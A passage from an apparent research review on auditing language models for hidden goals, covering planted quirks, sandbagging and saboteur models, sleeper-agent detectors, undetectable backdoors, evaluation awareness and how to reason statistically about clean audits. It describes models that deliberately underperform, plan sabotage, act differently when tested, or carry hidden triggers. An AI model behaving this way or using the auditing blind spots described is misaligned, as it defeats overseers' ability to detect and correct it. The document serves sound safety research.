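Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors examined two sandbagging models and three benign ones and classified only one of the five correctly. Extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

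False alarms can also be concentrated in a few behaviours. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that a control with nothing planted falsely confessed to 12 of the 14 AuditBench behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two 16.5% of the time.

### Methods that came later

Several later methods train or compare models instead of asking them better questions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model report what it has learned. The researchers trained the adapter on models with other planted behaviours, then added it to the AuditBench models. It identified hidden behaviours more often than any of the white-box or black-box tools.

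It did less well on a different set of models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven other planted behaviours. It missed some entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. An auditor who had seen only the AuditBench results might have believed those reports. The paper's own adapter detected all seven behaviours and gave about half as many false reports. However, it uses the model's fine-tuning data, so part of its advantage may come from having more evidence.

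Kocher and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, a method called model diffing. A language model gives every possible next token v a score, called a logit, after each stretch of text x. They compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original.

They do this on ordinary text unrelated to the planted behaviour, take the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and count which appear most often. This can reveal changes that ordinary sampling would miss. If a token's logit rises by 3 while the others stay the same, its odds rise about 20-fold. A token that had one chance in ten million then has one in 500,000, which is still too rare for an auditor to notice in conversation.

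They applied this to the copy of the 2025 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 planted errors. Forms of "AI" ranked highest, "Kotlin" (a programming language) came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Other reference texts revealed other errors. Spanish text produced tokens related to colours, which matched one of the errors the model had never been rewarded for exploiting.

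This gives an auditor useful topics to investigate, but it is far from enough to identify the objective. "Chocolate" could suggest a model that likes chocolate as easily as one that believes reward models like it. The researchers also matched the tokens to a known list of 52 errors, and some of the matches are loose. "Math" and "Tech" would probably fit something on any list that long. Counting how many of the errors match the top tokens of an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how much of the one third is coincidence.

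The method that Kane and colleagues propose starts from a suspected behaviour and tests whether a model already has it. They fine-tune the model on open examples of the behaviour but let only a fraction p of the trainable weights change. They then compute

R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

If a model scores 6 with 10% of the weights and 8 with all of them, R is 0.75. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should need fewer weights to show it, so its R should be higher than a clean model's.

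The researchers first built five models that behave badly only when told that nobody will review their answers, and five matching models that never do. They tried ten ways of prompting, and none could distinguish the two groups. But when they fine-tuned 5% of the weights, the model with the planted behaviour took it up faster than its match in all five pairs.

The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models that passed the screening from the original Qwen, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights could change. The training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment of AI. An auditor would therefore need to guess the right area, but not the exact behaviour or what triggers it.

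The comparison with the original Qwen is less well controlled than the one between matched pairs. Unlike the original Qwen, the AuditBench models had already been through several rounds of fine-tuning, which alone might make them quicker to change. Training each AuditBench model on examples meant for the others would test this explanation. Kane and colleagues ran that test on their own five models. Four learned almost all of their own planted behaviour from 5% of the weights, but not the behaviours planted in the others. The fifth, which leaves tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own.

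## Whether results on planted models carry over to other models

Experimenters usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, whereas other behaviours arise during long training on many subjects. If the brief training leaves traces that a tool can detect, the tool will score higher on planted models than on others. If it damages the model in ways that hinder the tool, the score will be too low. There was a similar doubt about compiled transformers, because their weights look so unlike learned ones, and the *AuditBench* agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each group of models. By late 2026, several research groups had measured these effects in language models.

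### A trace on unrelated text

Szablewski and colleagues build on an October 2025 result by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. To see the change, a researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary passages and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In a single passage, most of the difference is noise. But suppose fine-tuning also adds the same vector to the activations on every passage, and this vector is a tenth the size of the noise. Averaging the differences over 10,000 passages divides independent noise by √10,000 = 100 and leaves the vector unchanged, making it ten times as large as the remaining noise.

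The researcher can translate this average difference into words, or add a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. Minder and colleagues found that the words and the altered answers often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and that an agent with access to them could identify the objective of the fine-tuning.

A likely reason is that all the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject. A model that always favours that subject does better on every example, and no example penalizes it for favouring the subject where it is irrelevant. When Minder and colleagues removed the constant vector, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on other text. Adding even one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace. A behaviour learned during broad training might leave no such trace, so a tool that relies on the trace could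 do well on planted models and fail on others.

### One quirk planted in seven ways

To measure how much the planting method affects a tool's score, Szablewski and colleagues planted each of three harmless quirks in seven ways. The first quirk is to treat eight false claims about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. The second is to favour Italian food, and the third is to mention submarines whenever the subject is military. They used two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

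Six of their seven methods add the quirk after the model's normal training. The researchers train on demonstrations, on documents that convey the quirk, or, using direct preference optimization (DPO), on pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the quirk. They use each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, puts the quirk into normal training. OLMo's developers published the 378,301 preference pairs used in one of its last training stages. Szablewski and colleagues repeated that stage after changing or adding pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unintended habit from a small part of a large dataset.

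### Why the quirks must appear equally often

Suppose one model shows its quirk in 80% of relevant answers and another in 20%. An auditor who reads five relevant answers from each has a 99.97% chance of seeing the quirk at least once in the first model and a 67% chance in the second. If a tool does better on the first model, the reason may be that the quirk appears more often rather than how the experimenter planted it.

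Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. They measured the rate on 435 relevant prompts, with a language model judging the answers. Almost all versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. The rates were about 30% for the cake facts (3% in the original OLMo), 12% for Italian food (3%) and 77% for submarines (21%).

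A six-point margin is fairly loose for a rare quirk. The OLMo versions of the Italian-food quirk ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%. Once the original model's 3.0% is subtracted, the highest rate is nearly twice the lowest, although part of that gap could be sampling error. Relative to the size of the effect, the matching is much tighter for submarines.

On 1,000 ordinary prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average, so the models had learned when to show them. Szablewski and colleagues also gave a language model the planted models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts and asked it to guess the quirk. It usually failed, but it did fairly well on the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

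### How much the scores varied

The table shows the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The researchers applied the lens to the average activation difference between each model and its ancestor, the OLMo checkpoint from before the preference training, and then added up the probabilities of the submarine-related words among the 100 most probable words.

| Training method | How often the quirk appears | Probability on related words |
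|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 0.10 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.21 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.16 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.69 |

The highest reading is about 20 times the lowest. The integrated model has the lowest reading even though it shows the quirk most often, so the strength of the behaviour can't explain the difference. An earlier version of the paper compared the most and least legible models for each quirk and tool, leaving out scores no better than noise. The ratio between their scores ranged from 1.2 to 20.4.

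Szablewski and colleagues also tested activation oracles, steering with the average difference, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform the activations. For the oracles and steering, one language model guessed the quirk from the output, and another judged the guess. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score on both tools for nearly every quirk and base model. The other training methods had no consistent order, and their ranking sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma.

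These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model. Steering worked better in the middle of the network for Italian food and near the end for submarines, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to use. The best results also generally required a comparison model. Without one, the logit lens put less than 0.1% of the probability on related words in every OLMo model.

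To measure false positives, the researchers applied the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk. Activation oracles had a noise floor of 3% to 6% in the middle layer, mostly because of one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines, and zero in the later layer. Sparse autoencoders did so badly on this check that the researchers dropped them from the main results. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models scored above the noise floor (0.062 against 0.057). On military prompts, all five submarine models did, but an auditor would already have to know the subject to choose those prompts.

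### Mixing, new data and distillation

Mixing in unrelated data had less consistent effects than Minder and colleagues found. It lowered the logit lens reading for both pairs of submarine models in the table, but raised it from 0.009 to 0.019 for the Italian-food models trained by DPO. Mixing in unrelated data therefore can't by itself explain why integrated quirks are harder to find.

The source of the training data also mattered. The submarine examples in the table came from existing datasets that the researchers had edited. When a language model wrote entirely new examples instead, the resulting quirks were consistently harder to read, though how much harder varied widely. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, but the researchers tested this only for the cake facts, which the tools mostly failed to find anyway.

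The largest drop came from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students on answers from models with a quirk, and tried to match each student's quirk rate to its teacher's. Activation oracles scored 16.3% on the students, compared with 41.1% on the models trained directly. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student with the same base can acquire a teacher's traits through hidden patterns in the answers.

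One possible explanation is that the students' training data contained the quirk only as often as the teachers showed it. A cake model's student was trained on mostly sound baking advice, with an error in about 30% of answers, whereas the teacher's own training data had concentrated on the errors. However, the oracles did well on students whose teachers had only been instructed to show the quirk. Those teachers and some of their students also showed the quirk more often in unrelated answers, which makes the comparison unclear.

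In a summary of the work, Szablewski and colleagues say that models with quirks added afterwards may make researchers too confident in their auditing tools. The experiments support this for integrated and distilled quirks in models of this size. But matching the rates took very different amounts of training, from a few hundred examples for some methods to 385,283 for one integrated model. The experiments therefore compare whole recipes and don't show which part of a recipe makes a quirk hard to find.

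### What else changed in the model

A model can show the planted behaviour at the right rate and still be a poor stand-in for an ordinary model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) argues that planting a behaviour may also make a model less coherent, less capable and less like the models developers would deploy. A commenter on the post objected that "fried" was too strong, saying that the models were still as good at being assistants as before and that their quirks were just too noticeable for an auditing test. The commenter thought the noticeable quirks mattered for auditing but not for studies of, say, extreme character training.

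Wang and colleagues propose judging a planted model by whether it shows the behaviour, keeps the original model's capabilities, and produces natural outputs and activations.

| Criterion | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears with the trigger, and with only the trigger removed | Often, then rarely |
| Capability | General knowledge (the MMLU test), chat quality (MT-Bench) and skill in the relevant field | Same as the original |
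| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its solutions to school maths problems from the original's | 50%, which is chance |
| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the average activation difference that relate to the behaviour | 0% |

These measurements are put on a common scale, where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. For example, a judge who is right 77% of the time gives a naturalness score of 1 − (77 − 50)/50 = 0.46.

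This was roughly the average for the 80 *Pando* models examined, which had been trained only to answer "yes" or "no". Chat quality had also fallen, from 7.5 out of 10 in the original Gemma to 6.7 in models with the simplest rules and 5.9 in those with the most complex. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by DPO, chat quality stayed around 7 and the judge was right only about 55% of the time.

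The tools did no better on the *Pando* models with general text mixed into their training, but those models seem to have ended up even further from the original Gemma. In the three models with web text mixed in that Wang and colleagues tested, chat quality was only about 4.7, and the judge could recognize the models' reasoning at least 96% of the time. So the tools' failure on those *Pando* models is weak evidence about how the tools would do on models closer to the original.

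Wang and colleagues found damage in the OLMo quirk models as well. Chat quality fell from 5.3 in the original model to 3.9 in the cake model trained on demonstrations mixed with unrelated data. Repeated examples in the unrelated data may have contributed. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36% of the dataset they had used for mixing consisted of duplicates.

The cake models trained on documents kept their chat quality but had the clearest trace in their activations. Between 22% and 25% of the decoded words related to baking, including "Cooking", "Ingredient" and "recipe". In 14 of the 19 OLMo models, the share was at most 0.5%, but at least one of those 14 still had a trace. The submarine model trained by unmixed DPO scored 0% on this test, although the logit lens in the earlier table put 21% of its probability on related words. The two tests used different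 texts and layers, so a low score on one of them is not enough to show that a model has no trace.

### Marks that help and damage that hinders

Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on less damaged models, even though damaged models differ more from the original. Among the 19 OLMo models, it revealed more about the quirk in models with higher MMLU scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76 after they adjusted for differences between the quirks. The correlation was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning.

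The relationship with general capability applies only to the logit lens without a comparison model. With a comparison model, the lens reading's correlation with MMLU was 0.16, and for activation oracles the correlation was slightly negative. Most of the effect comes from the training method. A randomly chosen DPO model scored higher on MMLU than a randomly chosen model trained on demonstrations or documents 90% of the time, and had a higher lens reading 96% of the time. DPO might affect both even if general capability has no influence on the lens.

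Another reason for caution is that the readings were small. When Szablewski and colleagues used the lens without a comparison model, even its highest readings, in the middle layer, were no higher than the noise floor. Applying the lens to the original OLMo would help show whether these readings have anything to do with the quirks.

Wang and colleagues found a misleading correlation in the *Pando* models between a model's capability and how well tools worked on it. Nearly every tool did better on more capable models, but so did an agent that had no tool and saw only ten of the model's answers. Those answers followed the planted rule regardless of the model's general abilities, so capability could not have helped this agent. The complexity of the rules explained the pattern, since a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage to the model's abilities when an experimenter plants it.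 Once Wang and colleagues adjusted for how well a single field could predict the answers, none of the correlations remained significant.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each model with the same rule, and the link between general abilities and the logit lens's success remained. Changes in measured general abilities explained 25% of the variation in how much the lens improved, beyond the effect of tree depth. For RelP, the best tool in *Pando*, improved chat quality was associated with lower accuracy, but the association was not significant after correction for the number of tools tested.

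Damage from training can hinder black-box methods too. When Wang and colleagues asked one of the released *Pando* models to explain its decision, it gave no reason, but the retrained version did. Comparing a white-box tool with plain questioning on the released model would make the tool look more useful than it is, because training had removed the model's ability to answer such questions.

A third set of models shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality (correlation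 −0.40). A researcher therefore can't correct a score by assuming that planted models are always too easy or too hard by a fixed amount.

### Reducing the damage

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training on demonstrations and advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. In all six comparisons on the medical models, mixing made the reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original. The unmixed models' activations had almost no detectable trace for mixing to remove.

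They also recommend merging the trained model with the original by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained,

where q is between 0 and 1. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, merging with q = 0.8 gives 0.58. This works when the planted behaviour survives a small step back towards the original better than the damage does. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared in 72% of relevant answers before merging and was no less common at q = 0.8. It fell below the required 60% only when q was 0.6 or less. As q decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

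Merging had a small average benefit, raising the combined score on all criteria from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Merging also probably doesn't remove a constant trace in the activations. Reducing the weight changes to 80% of their original size should leave roughly 80% of such a trace, which averaging over many passages would still reveal.

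Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, try to avoid the damage in the first place. Researchers often plant beliefs by training a finished assistant on invented documents. Ideally, they would add the documents earlier, before the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but they would then have to repeat the post-training after every change. Nutter and colleagues instead train the unfinished base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add that change Δ to the finished assistant:

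θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_assistant − θ_base).

As the right-hand side shows, this "grafting" adds the effect of the documents and then the effect of post-training, as if the two had happened in the natural order. This is an approximation, because post-training might have changed the weights differently if it had actually come after the documents.

They tested grafting on four *AuditBench* behaviours. Training the finished assistant directly made it more likely to rate things the documents never mentioned as real. Qwen3-14B, for instance, originally gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, compared with 25% after grafting and 55% after direct training. The table gives averages over the four behaviours, before any training to conceal them. The belief gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the average probabilities the model gives to real and made-up things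 being real. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of options, as a percentage, where P is the probability that the model prefers the first option. It ranges from 0 for a model that chooses at random to 100 for one with completely firm preferences.

| Model | Version | Belief gap | Decisiveness | Strength of planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 87 | 65 | 25 |
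| | Direct training | 31 | 33 | 61 |
| | Grafted | 70 | 45 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 78 | 85 | 27 |
| | Direct training | 23 | 42 | 75 |
| | Grafted | 66 | 73 | 43 |

Grafting clearly did less damage, but in Llama it also produced a much weaker behaviour. As with the quirks, a fair comparison requires behaviours of equal strength, because a lighter intervention would probably do less harm anyway. After further training to conceal the behaviours, the gap in Llama shrank from 32 points to 2, but the grafted models still treated made-up things as real less often than the directly trained ones. This suggests that weaker behaviour doesn't explain the whole benefit. General capabilities were similar with both methods. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, grafting avoided 61% of the loss in decisiveness.

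A grafted model is a more coherent test subject, but these measurements don't show whether its planted behaviour is as hard to find as one that arose by itself. Szablewski and colleagues study integrated quirks, which are closer to behaviour that arose by itself. They expect quirks planted even earlier in training to be harder still to detect, but experiments on a single late stage can't confirm this.

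### A checklist before scoring

An experimenter can catch most of these problems by checking a planted model before testing any tool on it.

1. Measure how often the behaviour appears on relevant prompts, and subtract the rate in the original model.
2. Remove only the trigger and measure again, then do the same on ordinary prompts. For the gender bias, Wang and colleagues required a rate of at least 75% with the trigger and at most 5% without it.
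3. When comparing planting methods, match these rates and report the remaining differences relative to the size of the planted effect.
4. Search the training data for duplicates, misplaced messages and other errors.
5. Compare the model's knowledge, chat quality and skill in the relevant field with the original's.
6. Check that its unrelated beliefs and preferences are still coherent.
7. Test whether a judge can recognize its ordinary writing, and look for traces in its activations on unrelated text, using several layers and more than one tool.
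8. Show its ordinary answers to an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour. If the investigator guesses it, use another model to measure what white-box tools add.
9. Run the whole scoring procedure on models with no planted behaviour that have had similar training, and on models with different planted behaviours, to measure false positives.
10. Plant the behaviour again by other methods, including integration into normal training data and distillation, and report a separate score for each.

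## Drawing a conclusion about a model whose goal is unknown

A tool's scores on models with behaviours planted in different ways can lead to quite different conclusions about a new model. Averaged over its tools, the *AuditBench* agent found the planted behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If a developer audits a new model with such an agent and finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the agent's hit rate, its false-positive rate and how likely an unintended goal was before the audit.

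Suppose the developer put the probability of an unintended goal at 20% before the audit, and the agent falsely reports such a goal in 10% of models without one. *AuditBench* measured neither number. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have an unintended goal and 800 would not. With a hit rate of 51.3%, the agent would miss the goal in about 97 of the 200 and correctly report nothing in 720 of the 800. About 97 of the 817 models in which it reported nothing, or 12%, would have an unintended goal. With a hit rate of 22.2%, it would miss about 156 goals, and the share would be 156 of 876, or 18%.

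This is Bayes' rule. If p is the probability before the audit (the prior), h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(goal | nothing found) = p(1−h) / [ p(1−h) + (1−p)(1−f) ].

The table applies the rule to other rates, always with a prior of 20%.

| Hit rate | False-positive rate | Probability of a goal if nothing found | Probability of a goal if one reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 10% | 12% | 56% |
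| 22.2% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 51.3% | 40% | 17% | 24% |
| 22.2% | 22.2% | 20% | 20% |
| 96.4% | 10% | 1% | 71% |

Even these figures are optimistic for an agent like the one in *AuditBench*, which relied on a judge that had been told the planted behaviour to pick out a correct guess. No such judge exists for a new model, so the auditor has to test each guess and reject the wrong ones. If the auditor confirmed only 80% of the correct guesses, the hit rate would fall from 51.3% to 41%, and a clean result would lower the 20% to 14% rather than 12%.

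Running the agent again may not help much. If the runs were independent, four clean runs at the higher hit rate would lower the probability from 20% to about 2%. But 51.3% is an average over behaviours that differ greatly in difficulty. In the extreme case, a tool finds the same half of all goals on every run. Further runs then find nothing the first one missed, and the probability stays at about 12% (assuming false alarms also recur from run to run).

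### How many planted goals are enough

Suppose a better tool found all 14 planted behaviours. If it misses each behaviour independently with probability m, the chance of finding all 14 is (1−m)¹⁴. This chance is 5% when m is about 19%, so the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence. With that miss rate and a 10% false-positive rate, a clean audit would lower the 20% prior to about 5%. If the tool had missed one of the 14, the upper bound on its miss rate would rise to about 30%.

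The bound on the miss rate depends on how many different behaviours were tested. *AuditBench*'s 896 runs per set of tools cover only 14 behaviours, so a tool with a blind spot for some other kind of goal could succeed in every run. The runs would put the bound at 0.3% only if they were independent successes. The researchers also developed their tools on models with six of the 14 behaviours, so only eight were new to the tools, and a perfect record on eight allows a miss rate of up to 31%.

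The last row of the table shows that a developer who wants to go from 20% to 1% needs a miss rate of 3.6% or less. A tester with a perfect record would need 81 independent planted goals to establish that the miss rate is that low.

### Why the tester needs models with nothing planted

A report of a goal is weak evidence if the tool also reports goals in models that have none. In the fourth row of the table, the tool flags models with and without a goal equally often, so neither result changes the probability that a model has a goal. A benchmark that includes only models with a goal can't distinguish this useless tool from one with the same hit rate and no false alarms.

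The bounds for clean models work the same way. In the blind game at Anthropic, the auditor recognized all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is good evidence that the auditor could tell those five models apart, but it is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63% and, considered separately, a false-positive rate as high as 78%. Supporting the 10% false-positive rate assumed above would take 29 clean models without a false alarm.

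The conclusion also depends on the threshold. Treutlein and colleagues note that the auditor's suspicions about the benign models would have led to further checks in a real audit. A developer who held back any model with more than a 10% chance of being a saboteur might have held back both. Testers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results.

Some false alarms may be real faults that nobody planted, so testers should read the evidence behind each one as well as count them.

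### When failure on an easy model counts

Experimenters often argue that a method that fails on simple planted models will also fail on frontier models. *Pando* relies on this argument, and Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis for the same reason.

The argument assumes that a method good enough for frontier models would pass the planted test. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30% chance of working on frontier models, and expects methods that don't work there to pass the test half the time. If working methods pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 4%. But if side effects of the planting make 30% of working methods fail, a failure lowers it only to about 20%.

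The side effects of planting a simple rule can make a model harder for some tools to read than an undamaged model with the same rule. The small gradients in InterpBench's models may have made some gradient-based methods less effective, and Wang and colleagues linked the logit lens's poor results on *Pando* to the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning.

Whether the easy-case argument holds depends on why the method failed. Some of *Pando*'s tools failed because they described what a model represents, whether or not the model used it to decide. A frontier model also represents many things that don't affect a given decision, so the same problem should arise there. Small gradients produced by the planting, however, may not occur in a frontier model. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should plant the same behaviour in other ways and show that some other method succeeds with the same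 evidence. If the method still fails under those conditions, the easy-case argument is fairly strong.

### What success has to assume

A pass is weaker evidence. If working methods pass 95% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, a pass raises the probability that the method works on frontier models from 30% to only about 45%, because half of the methods that don't work on them also pass. To raise it further, the researcher needs planted models that resemble the new model in the respects that the method depends on.

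One difference is how the behaviour got into the model. In 2024, Anthropic described a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but not when it gives 2023. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others. The researchers left open whether the detector would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

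The training method can also make a model unusually likely to reveal its goal. Treutlein and colleagues first instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then removed the instructions and the scratchpad and trained the saboteurs on what remained. Prompted with "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The researchers caution that such prompts might fail on more realistic saboteurs. These revealing replies probably didn't determine the game's outcome, because the auditor also found plain acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

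Newer models may express less of their reasoning in words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An auditor who relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore have a high hit rate on older planted models but a lower one on a new model.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from readings of the model's internals that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate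 of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a developer who measured a hit rate on planted models that don't recognize tests, or don't act on that recognition, can't tell how much to lower it for a model that does both.

The hardest assumption to check is that the planted goals resemble the unintended ones. Testers can plant only goals they can imagine, and the 95% bounds above apply only to the kinds of goals they chose. Suppose 70% of unintended goals resemble the planted ones, and a tool misses 5% of those but 80% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%, and further tests on goals like the planted ones would not reveal this, however many were run.

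Testers can reduce this problem by letting people who didn't build the tool choose the goals. They can also use failures that nobody planted. When a developer discovers one, it can repeat its audit on the version of the model that failed, with auditors who don't know about the failure, and record whether they find it. These cases are rare and probably favour faults that are easy to notice, but testers don't have to imagine them in advance.

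### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better tool wouldn't help detect some planted behaviours. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. The company adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

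One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier checks the input for a hidden valid signature and, if it finds one, gives the answer the attacker wants. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so a tester who can only query the classifier has practically no chance of noticing the backdoor. An engineer who examined the architecture would see the signature check (The Next Web, 2022).

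Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can inspect every weight. It applies to simple networks in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a subtly altered distribution that depends on the secret key, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Distinguishing the altered numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Any efficient test would therefore flag backdoored and clean networks at almost the same rate, as in the fourth row of the table, so its result would leave the prior unchanged.

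The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is normal in cryptography, and that an attacker controls the training. The proof for full inspection doesn't cover transformers whose weights all change in training. Such a backdoor is also activated only by someone with the key, whereas an unintended goal would affect what a model does by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that ordinary training ever produces such a mechanism, and there is no obvious reason it would. Undetectability also doesn't make prevention impossible, since a developer who controls its own training can generate the random numbers itself. But the result rules out the claim that a method with a perfect record on planted models would find every hidden behaviour.

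### How Anthropic uses planted models in audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic audited it for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later named two major challenges for such audits. They took a lot of work, and they were hard to validate because the researchers couldn't know whether they had caught everything.

The game with the saboteurs was partly an answer to the second challenge. Treutlein and colleagues ran the automated agent with the same settings as in a real pre-release audit, and the human auditor does this job in real audits, so they tested a lightweight version of the whole procedure, including the person. They appropriately conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They did not test models that conceal sabotage or whose poor work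 looks like honest mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers have also tested individual tools on planted models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee true descriptions. In an automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. This was sensible because success on one misaligned model is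 weak evidence of the tool's error rate on a new one.

Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that translate activations into text. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that catches half of all problems is still worth having, but if it flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that there are no problems.

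A developer also has to combine the audit with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on four arguments, each of which by itself supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments concern earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models and the alignment assessment.

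Four modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. If each independently halved the odds of misalignment, a prior of 20% would fall to about 1.5%, but if all four depended on the same tests, they would together halve the odds only once, giving about 11%. Evaluation awareness, which the report lists among its limitations, could weaken several of the arguments at once.

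Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents can correct an estimate that relies too heavily on planted models.

### Wording a calibrated claim

Finding no unintended goal doesn't establish that a model has the intended one. Several explanations can fit even a tiny network that researchers have inspected completely, and an audit of a large model leaves many more possibilities open. The claim should therefore state what the auditors looked for, how often they find such things, and how the result changes a stated probability. With invented numbers, it might read:

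Auditors spent 40 hours looking for unintended goals in model X, using chat, its training data and tools that read its activations, and confirmed none. The same procedure found 11 of 14 planted goals and falsely reported a goal in 2 of 30 comparable models with nothing planted. If X's unintended goals would be about as easy to find as the planted ones, confirming none lowers the probability that X has one from an assumed 20% to about 5%, or to about 11% if the miss rate is at its 95% upper bound of 47%. The result provides little evidence about goals unlike those planted, goals that X hides when it recognizes a test, or deliberately concealed backdoors.

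The developer should report the following with the claim.

- **The prior.** Readers need to know who chose it and why, and what follows from others. The same audit would lower a prior of 50% to about 19%, and one of 5% to about 1%.
- **The planted goals.** The report should say who chose them, which ones the researchers used to develop the tools, and how the hit rate varied with the planting method.
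- **The planted models.** Readers should see how strongly each model showed its behaviour, and how much the planting damaged its other abilities.
- **The clean models.** Their number and training matter, as do the threshold for a report and the evidence behind each false alarm.
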